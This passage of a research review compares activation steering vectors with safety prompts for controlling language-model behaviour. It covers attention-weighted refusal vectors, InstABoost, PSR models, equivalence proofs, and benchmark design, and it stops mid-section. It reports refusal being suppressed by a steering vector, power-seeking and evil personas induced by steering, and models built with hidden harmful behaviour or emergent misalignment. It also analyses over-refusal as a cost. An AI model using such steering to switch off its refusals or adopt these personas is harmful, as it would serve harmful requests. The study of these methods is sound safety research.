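In the made-up example, the first prompt gets a label of 0.30 and the second 0.12. To see why this might help, suppose the prefix moved the first prompt's activation by $(2,0)$, along the concept, and the second's by $(0,1)$, unrelated to it. The plain average of these shifts is $(1, 0.5)$. Weighting them by attention changes the average to about $(1.43, 0.29)$ and raises its cosine similarity with the concept from 0.89 to 0.98. An RFM's predictor also has to fit larger values on prompts with more attention to the prefix, although the RFM does not compute this weighted average.

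Soft labels raised the average score on Llama 3.1 8B from 78.2% to 94.8%, with every kind of concept above 90%. Linear regression improved even more, from 50.8% to 83.5%.

These scores are inflated because Davarmanesh and colleagues tried several steering strengths on each question and counted the best answer. A deployed model has to use a strength chosen before the question arrives. If each strength had an independent 30% chance of producing a passing answer, the best of six would pass 88% of the time. Answers at neighbouring strengths are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller. The soft labels were also tested at ten strengths and the ordinary labels at six, but this doesn't explain the improvement, since ordinary labels still averaged about 78% with the same range of strengths.

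The improvement is less reliable in larger models. Soft labels raised the score from 74.7% to 83.0% on Llama 3.3 70B but lowered it from 83.0% to 72.5% on Llama 3.1 70B. With three times as much training data, soft labels scored slightly higher on Llama 3.1 70B, at 84.3% against 83.4%. That experiment also rescaled the activations and labels, so the extra data may not fully explain the change.

### Choosing layers with a permutation test

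The last part of the method ranks layers by how often the chosen token gives unusually high attention to the prefix. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own set of weights. For each head and prompt, Davarmanesh and colleagues shuffle the chosen token's attention weights among the earlier positions 500 times and count how often the prefix positions receive at least as much attention as before shuffling. If this happens in no more than about 1% of shuffles, the attention counts as significant. They leave out the token's attention to itself and to the first token of the prompt, which tends to attract attention regardless of its content.

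For example, suppose a prompt has 12 eligible positions, three of them in the prefix, and those three hold the largest weights. There are 220 ways to choose three positions from 12, so about one shuffle in 220 matches the real result. This gives a p-value of about 0.005, which is significant. The layer's concept enrichment score is the average number of significant results over heads and prompts.

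The test shows that attention concentrates on the prefix, but not that the concept causes this. Any instruction at the start of the prompt might pass the test, including one about punctuation. A neutral prefix would be a useful control here too.

On a sample of 25 concepts, steering the highest-scoring layers worked much better than steering the lowest-scoring ones. But for Llama 3.1 8B, steering every layer except the first worked best. The researchers always left out the first layer because including it made the steering strength hard to tune. For Llama 3.3 70B, steering around 70 of the 80 layers worked best, and steering about half of them worked nearly as well. The headline scores come from steering all layers but the first, so they don't depend on this way of choosing layers.

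The scores show that concepts appear at different depths in different models. They were highest in layers 5 to 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, in the earlier layers of Llama 3.3 70B, and in the later layers of the Qwen models.

### What the results mean for a safety direction

None of the 512 concepts is a safety property, and concepts such as fear of marriage or fondness for Boston may behave quite differently from refusal. The paper's only safety test was suppressing refusal, which the method achieved. This shows that the vector affects refusal, but not that adding it would make a model safer.

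The contrast sets make that doubtful. The refusal vector comes from ordinary statements with and without an instruction to refuse. The data contain no harmful requests, so the RFM could not learn from them to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A vector that represents the instruction well would probably make the model refuse everything.

A better contrast for safety would put a conditional instruction, such as "refuse if the request is dangerous", before both harmful and harmless requests. Soft labels might then be particularly useful, because if the final tokens attend more to the instruction when a request is harmful, the fitted direction would depend more on the harmful requests. Davarmanesh and colleagues did not test this, but anyone with access to the attention weights could check whether attention differs in this way before fitting a direction.

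The list of candidate tokens would also need to include the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found the clearest grouping by harm. All four current candidates come after the request, so the search can't select that token at any layer.

The method produces one vector per layer rather than, strictly, a single direction, so steering Llama 3.1 8B involves 31 vectors. They might all point in similar directions or represent different parts of the concept, and a high score for the whole set doesn't show which is true.

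There is some evidence that RFM vectors can increase refusal where it is wanted, though it comes from work that did not use attention to choose tokens. Hsu and colleagues used activations from the last token to steer four models towards refusing toxic requests from the ToxicChat dataset, with an average success rate of 95.0% at a fixed strength. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* had named adapting to specific inputs as a next step for the *Science* work. Hsu and colleagues did this by training a vector that sets the strength at each layer and token, but the success rate for refusal was about the same, at 94.5%. Steering towards refusal barely affected performance on ordinary instructions but could considerably reduce it on narrower tasks.

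As a control, Hsu and colleagues replaced the RFM vectors with random directions and trained only the strengths, using ten examples of the desired answers. On ToxicChat, the random directions did about as well as the RFM ones. With a fixed strength, random directions rarely worked on any task. So if the strength is trained, successful steering is very weak evidence that a direction represents safety, and the test should include a random direction. RFM and random directions differed much more in how well they detected concepts. Averaged over tasks and layers, RFM directions were 93 to 97% accurate, compared with 66 to 68% for random ones.

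### Raising attention to the instruction itself

A simpler option is to leave the instruction in the prompt and make the model pay more attention to it. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, do this with a method called InstABoost. Before attention weights become shares that sum to 1, they are unrestricted scores. InstABoost adds a constant $B$ to the score of every instruction token, in every head and layer. If the instruction would have received a share $\psi$ of a token's attention, it now receives

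$$\psi' = \frac{M\psi}{M\psi + 1 - \psi}, \qquad M = e^B$$

With $M = 5$, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.36. The method needs neither contrast sets nor a direction, but someone still has to write a good instruction.

Guardieiro and colleagues analyse boosting in a simplified model where attention applies logical rules. If $m$ applicable rules come from the instruction and $k$ from everything else, the competing text needs more influence to override the instruction, by a factor of roughly

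$$\frac{mM + k}{m + k}$$

With $M = 5$ and one instruction rule against nine others, the factor is 1.4, but against 99 others it is only 1.04. A boost that protects a safety prompt in a short exchange may therefore do little in a long conversation. Raising $M$ further can suppress information the model needs to answer the question.

On Llama 3 8B, the method worked well for style and personality. Boosting the instruction raised success from 69.3% with the instruction alone to 88.0% for emotions, and from 86.0% to 92.5% for personas that seek power or wealth. It did not help with the task closest to safety, completing sentences without toxic language. The instruction alone succeeded 64% of the time and the boosted instruction 62%, a difference well within the margin of error. The best steering vector reached 48%.

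The comparison with steering vectors needs some caution. The difference in means and a method based on principal components have identical scores on all five groups of tasks, which is surprising for two different vectors. Both scored 1.5% on personas, below the model's 16% without steering. A better-tuned vector might have come closer to InstABoost.

Boosting attention to an instruction can also make a model ignore the user's question. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) dynamically increases the share of attention that goes to selected parts of the prompt. When Guardieiro and colleagues used this method to make a model sound sad and set the target share to 0.4, the model talked about its sadness and ignored a question about how to define art. A safety prompt with too much attention might similarly produce warnings instead of answers. Answers stayed more relevant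 with InstABoost, but the tests did not measure over-refusal. InstABoost also strengthens any instruction it is applied to, including an unsafe one.

### Steering inside attention

Other methods add vectors to the quantities from which attention is computed. Each token has a query, which the model compares with the keys of earlier tokens to get the attention scores, and a value, which holds the information that attention copies. *DISCO* (2025) adds a difference in means to these quantities and proves that adding one vector $s$ to every key has no effect. The reason is that the score of token $i$ changes from $q \cdot k_i$ to

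$$q \cdot (k_i + s) = q \cdot k_i + q \cdot s$$

and adding the same amount to every score leaves the shares unchanged. Adding $s$ to the query instead adds $s \cdot k_i$, which differs between tokens, so attention moves towards tokens whose keys lie further along $s$.

Query steering can draw attention away from tokens the model needs. *Don't Lose Focus* gives an example in which a steered model responded to a maths problem with a request for the cost of some items instead of working out the profit. A correction that protects attention to important tokens kept accuracy on GSM8K at 70%, much higher than with uncorrected steering. The target behaviour was power-seeking, so the experiment tested control over the model rather than whether steering could make it safer.

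Steering refusal may not depend much on changing attention weights. When *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) adds a difference-in-means vector to the activations but keeps all attention weights as they would be without steering, the effect on refusal hardly changes. Blocking the vector's influence on the attention values changes average attack success by at least 45%. Attention weights may therefore help to find a refusal direction even though steering with that direction barely acts through them.

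The opposite seems to hold for some other unsafe behaviours. *Feature-Resolved Attention* (Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues) splits attention into contributions from individual features and tests steering on models that researchers had deliberately made unsafe. In a 33-million-parameter model with a hidden harmful behaviour, steering suppressed the behaviour completely and in 20% of cases restored the original text word for word. For emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely, intervening on queries and keys gave close to 40% more control than conventional steering. This is the clearest evidence so far that attention-based steering can make a model safer, but the method adjusts particular interactions between features rather than adding one direction everywhere.

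## Whether an added vector can reproduce the effect of a prompt

Boosting attention to an instruction leaves it in the prompt, whereas a steering vector is meant to replace it. Many vectors are computed by comparing activations with and without an instruction, so one would expect them to reproduce much of its effect. How much they reproduce depends on how the instruction changes the activations at each token.

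### The prompt shift, token by token

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measure the prompt shift at every token of an answer. They let a model write the answer with an instruction in the prompt, then run the model on the same answer without the instruction. Both runs contain the same answer tokens, so the activations can be subtracted one token at a time. If $h_i$ is the activation of token $i$ without the instruction, then

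$$h_i^{\text{prompt}} = h_i + \delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the prompt shift. This is true by definition, so adding the right $\delta_i$ at every token reproduces the prompted activations exactly. But finding $\delta_i$ means running the prompt, and the useful question is whether a simpler rule comes close.

A constant steering vector would be enough if every shift had the same direction and length. Heyman and Vandeputte consider a single direction plausible, given the other evidence for directions in language models. But the lengths clearly differ. When a prompt made Llama 3.2 3B sycophantic, the length of the shift at layer 16 varied widely between tokens. It was large at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery, and close to zero at many other tokens. Other traits and models showed the same pattern.

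Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, point out that if the same vector $v$ is added at every token, the total squared error $\sum_i \lVert \delta_i - v \rVert^2$ is smallest when $v$ is the average of the shifts $\delta_i$. This is a reason to use the average prompt shift, but even the average can reproduce the prompt's effect poorly. Suppose a prompt moves the activations at four tokens by 4, 0, 0 and 0 along a direction. The average is 1, and adding 1 at every token leaves errors of 3, 1, 1 and 1. This reduces the total squared error only from 16 to 12, and it moves the activations at three tokens that the prompt did not affect.

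### Predicting a strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte keep the single direction and let the strength vary:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,r, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

They call this a Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) model. The vector $w$ and the number $b$ determine how strongly each token is steered, given its activation. For example, with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -1$, a token with activation $(3, 1)$ gets a strength of 2, and a token with activation $(0.5, 2)$ gets 0.

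A PSR model learns the strength from the prompt's effect, whereas AlphaSteer fits its strength to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The training data for each personality trait came from 20 questions, each combined with five instructions that bring out the trait. The language model wrote ten answers to each combination, and Heyman and Vandeputte kept only coherent answers that showed the trait. They then trained $w$, $b$ and $r$ either to make the steered activations match the prompted ones or only to make the words of the prompted answer more likely.

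The table shows how strongly three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) appeared in the answers, on a scale of 0 to 100. Strong steering can make answers incoherent, so the researchers adjusted $\alpha$ until each method's answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. Every vector in the table except the difference in means was trained on activations.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
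|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, difference in means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, trained constant vector | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, strength for each token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, trained constant vectors | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, strength for each token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength helped in all three models when only one layer was steered. It made little difference when every layer was steered, and in the smallest model the constant vectors did slightly better. So a constant vector doesn't accurately describe what the prompt does to individual tokens, but a set of them can control behaviour about as well as the prompt. All three traits are undesirable, so this tests control rather than safety.

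On AxBench, the PSR model that steers all layers scored 0.871 out of 2 with Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 with Gemma 2 9B, ahead of prompting at 0.731 and 1.075. These scores are weaker evidence than the persona results about how well steering imitates a prompt, because the PSR model learned from a stronger model's answers, which were better than the steered model's own prompted answers. With Gemma 2 2B, the PSR model scored higher than prompting for including the concept (1.064 compared with 0.719) but lower for answering the question (1.427 compared with 1.760).

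### Instructions that one direction can't capture

Formatting instructions were harder. Heyman and Vandeputte tested instructions to answer in a particular language and 12 instruction types from IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether an answer follows an instruction. Gemma 2 9B complied 85.7% of the time with prompting and 71.9% with the best PSR model. For the other three language models, the best PSR model was within four percentage points of prompting.

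The difficulty comes partly from five format types that need extra information, such as how many sections to write. "Include two sections" and "include three sections" require different answers, but they share one PSR model, which cannot represent the number. Without those five types, a PSR model that steers all layers beat prompting in three of the four language models, but Gemma 2 9B still did better with the prompt.

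For several types of instruction, training also barely reduced the distance between the steered and prompted activations. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that one direction is not enough for these instructions. They are probably right, but the problem could also be their rule for setting the steering strength, which is only a linear function with negative values set to zero. Principal components of the prompt shifts would help distinguish these explanations. If one component explained nearly all of the variation around zero, one direction would be enough and the strength rule would be the problem.

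Training on the words of the answer usually worked better on these tasks than training to match activations. In Phi-3 mini, it raised compliance from 48.8% to 69.0% for PSR models that steer all layers. A vector can therefore produce the requested behaviour through different activations when it can't reproduce the prompt's.

Nobody in this work tried to replace a safety prompt. A PSR model seems better suited to replacing one than an average prompt shift, because its strength can differ between harmful and harmless requests. But unlike Zheng and colleagues' trained safety prompts, a PSR model with a positive $\alpha$ can't move harmless requests away from refusal, because $\lambda$ is never negative.

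### How close the activations get

To measure how well a method imitates the prompt internally, Heyman and Vandeputte use the relative error

$$\frac{\lVert \delta_i - \delta_i^{\text{steer}} \rVert}{\lVert \delta_i \rVert}$$

where $\delta_i^{\text{steer}}$ is the total change that steering has made to token $i$ by a given layer. Zero means a perfect match, and 1 means that the steered activation is as far from the prompted one as an unsteered activation would be.

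Methods that steer a single layer had errors above 1 at that layer, which means the steered activations were less like the prompted ones than the unsteered activations were. The error dropped below 1 in later layers. These layers apparently turn a uniform change into something closer to the prompt's uneven pattern, which helps explain why constant vectors work at all.

The PSR model that steers all layers came much closer. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, its error from layer 10 onward was lower than the error between different wordings of the same instruction. This standard is sensible, since few people would say that a paraphrase has a different effect, but it is easier to meet than it sounds. The model trains on all five wordings together, and nothing in its input identifies the wording, so it learns something like their average, which is closer to each wording than the wordings are to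 one another. If the five differed from their common effect independently and by similar amounts, the average would be about 37% closer.

A close match also doesn't identify the direction that the prompt uses. In some layers, the PSR model and the constant vectors both matched the prompted activations well, but their steering vectors had low cosine similarity to each other. Steering at many layers can divide the same total change among them in many ways, so each training run or method would give a different "real" safety direction. Heyman and Vandeputte recommend replacing the prompt's effect at one layer at a time, with the prompt still acting at all the others.

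Measuring the prompt's effect can at least help choose which layer to steer. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier work found best for single-layer steering was either the last layer where the prompt made a large new contribution or the one just after it.

### Matching an added token inside attention

A prompt affects later tokens only through attention, so steering would have the same effect on them if it could make attention produce the same output. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that it can in a simplified setting, where the prompt is one token $p$ added after the request and steering changes only the request's last token, $t$.

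The output of an attention head is a weighted average of the tokens' values:

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the query of the token that receives the information, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d$ is the length of the query. Adding $p$ puts one more term in each sum. Steering can have the same effect if the changed token $t$ takes over the contributions of both tokens:

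$$a_t' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v_t' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

Suppose $t$ has weight 1 and value 2, and $p$ has weight 3 and value 6. The steered token then needs a weight of 4 and a value of $(1 \times 2 + 3 \times 6)/4 = 5$, so steering must raise its value by 3 and its attention score by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

A single vector has to produce both the right value and the right attention weight. Zhu and Zhu first choose a vector that gives the right value, then add a multiple of another direction to correct the weight. The theorem requires that there be a direction that changes the token's attention score without changing its value.

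The proof also covers only a single head in a single layer, assumes that the query and the other tokens' activations are the same in both cases, and leaves out position information and normalisation. The vector depends on the request, the prompt token and the query, so it cannot be computed once and reused everywhere.

### Why a longer prompt is harder to match

Every later token has a different query, and the same vector may not work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu show that the match still holds if the new query gives $p$ and $t$ the same relative weight as before, and if the steering vector still multiplies $t$'s weight by the same factor. Each condition stops the query from changing along one direction, so a 128-dimensional query can still change freely along at least 126 independent directions.

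With more prompt tokens, the relative weights of all of them must stay the same. A prompt of $m$ tokens and one steered token rule out up to $m + 1$ directions, so a prompt of 127 tokens could rule out all 128. Steering more tokens can also rule out more directions, because it adds keys whose relative weights must be preserved. For a vector outside the permitted directions, the error is at most proportional to its distance from them.

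Measurements on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, agreed with this result even though the model has the components that the proof leaves out. The error was very small when the query changed only in permitted directions, grew as the change moved further from those directions, and tended to be larger with more prompt or steered tokens.

An exact match is even harder with several heads, because the same vector has to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu construct an example in which steering can match the prompt's effect on either of two heads alone, but not on both at once. Matching both would require a positive number $u$ with $u/(1 + e^u) \approx 0.42$, but that fraction is always below 0.37. In other cases, errors in different heads can cancel when the layer combines their outputs.

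The proof does not extend the match to a whole model. Steering at one layer changes the queries and activations at later layers, which the theorem holds fixed. Once the model starts writing, if one word differs, the context for everything after it also changes. Zhu and Zhu say that they have not established equivalence during free generation.

They do report a link to ordinary steering vectors. When they solved for a vector that reproduced a safety prompt's attention output as well as possible across all heads, it had a positive cosine similarity with the difference in means at every layer they examined. They call the two "highly correlated" in the main text but describe partial alignment in the appendix, which is less likely to overstate the link.

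### Steering only the beginning of an answer

A prompt comes before the answer but influences all of it. Zhu and Zhu therefore tried a method they call Prefix Steering, which adds an ordinary difference-in-means vector only at the last prompt token and sometimes at the first few tokens of the answer. They compared it with steering throughout the answer, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion.

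The safety experiments measured how often the models responded safely to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. In OLMo 3 7B, steering only a short prefix of the answer kept most of the safety gained from steering the whole answer and reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy less. In one example, a vector added at the last prompt token led the model to open with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering.

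A stronger push can partly make up for a shorter one. If attention weights stayed the same, adding a vector of strength $\lambda$ at several tokens would have the same effect on a later token as adding it at one of them with strength

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\text{total attention to all the steered tokens}}{\text{attention to the chosen token}}$$

If two tokens receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, steering only the first would take four times the strength to match steering both. This formula, which divides the strength by the steered token's share of the attention, came closest to matching attention outputs in OLMo 3 7B. It doesn't necessarily give the best strength for behaviour, because perfectly imitating steering throughout the answer would also reproduce the loss of accuracy.

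The comparison with full steering may make the short prefixes look somewhat better than they are. For the additive vectors, Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths, each ten times the last. Among the strengths that kept at least 80% of the original capability score, they chose the one with the best control. The best strength for full steering could easily have fallen between two of the four they tried.

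Whether steering or prompting worked better depended on the task. Steering was better than the safety prompt at getting safe responses to HarmBench. Prompting did well on positive sentiment, politeness and boxing the final answer to a maths problem, while steering was better at getting that answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to box their answers, so a prompt asking for plain text has to overcome that tendency. A similar explanation might apply to safety if a model tends to answer harmful requests, but they did not test this.

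The safety result may depend on the wording of the safety prompt, which was only two short sentences. Zheng and colleagues found that wording can matter a great deal. The experiments also included no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so over-refusal might have gone unnoticed.

The vector's definition is also a little puzzling. Zhu and Zhu describe it as the average for benign examples minus the average for harmful ones, the reverse of the contrast that Arditi and colleagues used to produce refusal. The harmful examples may have included harmful answers, in which case moving away from them would make sense. Otherwise, it is hard to see why adding this vector would make a model refuse.

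Prefix Steering also controlled the format of final answers that came after long stretches of reasoning. The initial steering might have a lasting effect on the activations, or it might change the first words, which then influence the rest. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but one could test the second by copying the first few steered words into an unsteered run and checking whether the same behaviour follows. For refusal it very likely would, since answers that begin with "Sorry, I cannot help" rarely go on to comply.

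### Prompts and vectors as changes in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare the two methods by their effect on answers. They treat a model as if it held a degree of belief in a hidden concept, such as "I am answering as a narcissist". Examples in the prompt count as evidence for the concept, and a steering vector changes the prior, which is the belief before any evidence. In Bayesian statistics, evidence and prior add up when one writes probabilities as log-odds. If $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the concept, their model becomes

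$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{s}$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples and $b$ is the starting point. The exponent $s$ is below 1, so each new example adds less than the one before. Converting log-odds back to probabilities gives an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid. Behaviour should therefore change slowly at first, then quickly, then level off, as either the strength or the number of examples increases.

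The formula also predicts how many examples it takes for the behaviour to become more likely than not. With the made-up values $b = -4$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, it takes 16 examples in an unsteered model. Steering towards the concept with a strength of 1 reduces this to 4, and steering away from it with the same strength raises it to 36. A vector could in principle protect a model against long prompts that gradually lead it to adopt a harmful persona, although enough examples would still overcome it.

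Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including narcissism and psychopathy, and up to 128 examples. Each question asked whether the language model would make a certain statement. "Yes" matched the persona for only half of the questions, so a general tendency to say "Yes" could not produce the result. The fitted model's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities, and the correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which behaviour switched. Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results.

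This is good evidence that the effects of examples and steering add up in log-odds, at least on average and for yes-or-no questions, but it is weaker evidence about belief. The formula has four adjustable numbers, the steering strengths left out of the fit mostly lay between those used in it, and a high correlation is easy to get when probabilities follow a smooth curve from near 0 to near 1. A vector that made certain answers more likely, without changing anything one would call a belief, could add the same constant.

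Bigelow and colleagues also report limits to this account. Very strong steering brought the answers back to chance, and in some models, such as Phi-4 mini, steering had no clear effect. They used examples as prompts, so their results don't show how a one-line safety instruction would fit into the formula.

A safety vector that adds a constant to the log-odds of refusal for every request produces the kind of uniform shift that causes over-refusal. Adding 3 to the log-odds would raise the chance of refusing a harmful request from 73% to 98%, but it would also raise the chance of refusing a harmless one from 2% to about 27%. If a safety prompt works mainly by making refusal more likely, a fixed vector could reproduce that part of its effect, including the over-refusal.

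### Same activations, same attention output or same behaviour

Whether a vector and a prompt are equivalent depends on what has to match, and the strictest requirement is identical activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so they produce only finitely many points in activation space, and adding a vector has zero probability of landing exactly on one of them. The proof covers difference-in-means vectors. Someone could choose a vector that matches a prompt's activations at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

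Exact equality is too strict to be useful here, though. The proof builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so a safety prompt and a copy with one word changed would not count as equivalent either. A zero probability of an exact match also doesn't limit how close the activations can be. Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison with paraphrases is therefore more informative for anyone trying to replace a prompt.

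Equal attention outputs are a weaker requirement, since different keys and values can produce the same weighted average. Zhu and Zhu's theorem shows that a vector can meet this requirement exactly, but only for one head at a time and with everything else fixed. Attention therefore doesn't rule out replacing a prompt token with a vector, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular vector will replace a whole safety prompt.

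Someone running a model usually wants equal behaviour, which can hold without either of the others. In a small example from *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), vectors recovered from the effect of added text got Gemma 2 2B to answer in German on up to 80% of 30 prompts. Mazzawi and colleagues replaced instructions with a constant vector and a matrix at every layer of Gemma 3 1B. When the model rewrote toxic sentences, its output was about as toxic as with the instruction (6.2% against 6.7%) but preserved the original meaning less well. Its accuracy at naming the capitals of countries was 47.6%, compared with 79.0% with the instruction.

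Both parts of that result apply to safety. A vector can match a prompt on one measured property and fall short on another, and it can replace one instruction well and another badly. A claim that a vector replaces a prompt should compare their answers request by request, not just their refusal rates, because if each makes a model refuse 90% of harmful requests, they could still disagree on as many as 20% of them.

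## Comparing prompts and vectors fairly

Someone who only wants safer behaviour needs to know whether a prompt or a vector works better, not how to reproduce a prompt with a vector. Published results on this disagree. Prompts are far better than simple vectors at putting a chosen topic into a model's answers, about equally good at giving the model a personality, and worse when users try to override the prompt. Some of this disagreement is real, because the tasks differ, but some comes from how researchers ran the comparisons.

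### A protocol

Prompts and vectors should get the same tuning effort. A researcher who tries ten strengths for a vector should also try ten wordings for the prompt, and should choose among them using requests that aren't in the final test. Otherwise the vector may look better only because the researcher tried more versions of it. Suppose ten strengths all have a true attack success rate of 20%, and the researcher measures each on 100 requests. The standard error is 4 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 14%. The measured rate for a single untuned prompt that is just as good will average 20%.

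Rival methods need tuning too. When Sheng and colleagues tested CAST, which steers only requests that look harmful, it more than halved attack success in Qwen2.5 7B. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used seven kinds of jailbreak on that model, but CAST lowered attack success only from 58.6% to 58.0%. Sheng and colleagues' own method, AlphaSteer, also did much worse when *Self-Guard* reran it on Qwen3 8B. The share of HarmBench requests that the model answered rose from 35.5% to 36.3%, and accuracy on competition maths fell from 92.2% to 65.8%. Poor tuning may not be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 8B reasons at length before answering.

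Prompts and vectors should also be compared on the same requests and with the same judge, or a difference between test sets or judges can look like a difference between methods. In Dang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B with CAST resisted every attack of two kinds and none of a third, so its average depends heavily on how many attacks of each kind are included. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 answers that a language model had already scored. The people and the model ranked the five methods in the same order, but the second-best method got 0.50 out of 2 from the people and 0.66 from the model. None of the five methods was a prompt, so a judge could still favour prompted text over steered text, or the reverse.

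Prompts and vectors should be compared at steering strengths where their answers are equally coherent. A strong vector can produce the wanted behaviour often but make the text unusable. This is a bigger problem in safety tests, because a garbled answer to a harmful request contains nothing harmful and may count as a successful defence. Xenos and colleagues report each method's best score among settings where fluency and relevance both exceed 85%. The choice of cutoff can affect how far one method leads another. Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitating vectors had their largest lead over other vectors when the answers had to be highly coherent.

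The test also needs harmless requests, both everyday ones and ones that only sound dangerous, because otherwise a method could score well by refusing everything. The cleanest approach is to find a steering strength and a prompt wording that lead the model to refuse harmless requests equally often, then compare attack success at those settings.

The protocol also needs attacks designed specifically for prompts and others designed for vectors. An attack written to defeat a prompt may not affect a vector at all, which would make the vector look more robust than it is.

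Finally, the test should have four conditions: neither method, the prompt, the vector, and both. Without the combined condition, a researcher may choose between two methods that work best together. Without the separate ones, the vector may get credit for what the prompt did. If $L$ is the log-odds of refusing harmful requests in each condition, the interaction is

$$I = L_{\text{both}} - L_{\text{prompt}} - L_{\text{vector}} + L_{\text{neither}}$$

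An interaction of zero means the two effects add up. A positive interaction means each method strengthens the other, and a negative one means they partly duplicate each other. The same calculation on harmless requests shows whether over-refusal adds up too.

### What AxBench measures

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of prompts and vectors. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts are labels for features that were found in these models by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into many separate features. For each concept, the vector methods could learn from 72 answers that contain it and 72 that don't. For the prompt, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

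The models then answered ordinary instructions, and a judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($s_c$), for responding to the instruction ($s_i$) and for fluency ($s_f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_c + 1/s_i + 1/s_f}$$

or 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer that scores 2 for the concept and 1 for each of the others gets 1.2, while a fluent, relevant answer without the concept gets nothing. Each concept had ten instructions. The researchers chose the best of 14 strengths on five of them and scored the vector on the other five.

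| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |

At layer 20, the prompt scored about four times as high as the difference in means in the smaller model and over three times as high in the larger one. (A prompt has no layer, but its score varies between columns because each layer has its own list of concepts.) Unequal tuning can't explain this gap, because the vectors' strength was chosen from 14 options while the prompt had only one version, which if anything favoured the vectors.

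Other vectors can do better than the difference in means, though. The last row comes from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Their method, RePS, trains a vector to make answers with the concept more likely than ordinary answers, and they tried 72 combinations of training settings for each method on these two models. The trained vector closed about three-quarters of the gap with the prompt at layer 20 of the 9B model and beat the prompt at layer 10 of the 2B model. In Gemma 3 27B it scored 1.269, below the prompt's 1.547.

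Sparse autoencoders also averaged only 0.165 in the original benchmark. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and label the features, which raised the score close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. A low AxBench score may therefore reflect a poorly chosen vector more than the limits of vectors in general.

Prompts still led on AxBench in October 2026, when Xenos and colleagues tested their confound-removing vectors in Gemma 2 9B. The prompt scored 1.03 and the vectors 0.84. The vectors scored higher on the other three tests, with 92.2 against 71.9 for truthful and informative answers, 82.4 against 70.4 for personality, and 89.4 against 76.7 for emotion. But Xenos and colleagues tuned the vectors separately for each concept, while the prompt was one short instruction. That instruction lowered Gemma's score on the truthfulness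 test from 79.5 to 71.9, so even a little tuning would have ruled it out.

These results are weak evidence about safety. AxBench rewards a method for putting the same concept into every answer, whereas a safety method that pushes every answer in the same direction causes over-refusal. The instructions in AxBench are harmless, and nobody attacks the model. Even an appropriate refusal would probably score badly because it doesn't respond to the instruction. Naming a topic in the prompt also gives the model the relevant words directly, an advantage that may not carry over to safety.

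### Fifty behaviours

A wider range of behaviours gives a more mixed picture. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 of them, using a difference in means at layer 15. The prompt followed a fixed template that told the model who it was and then asked the question. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100:

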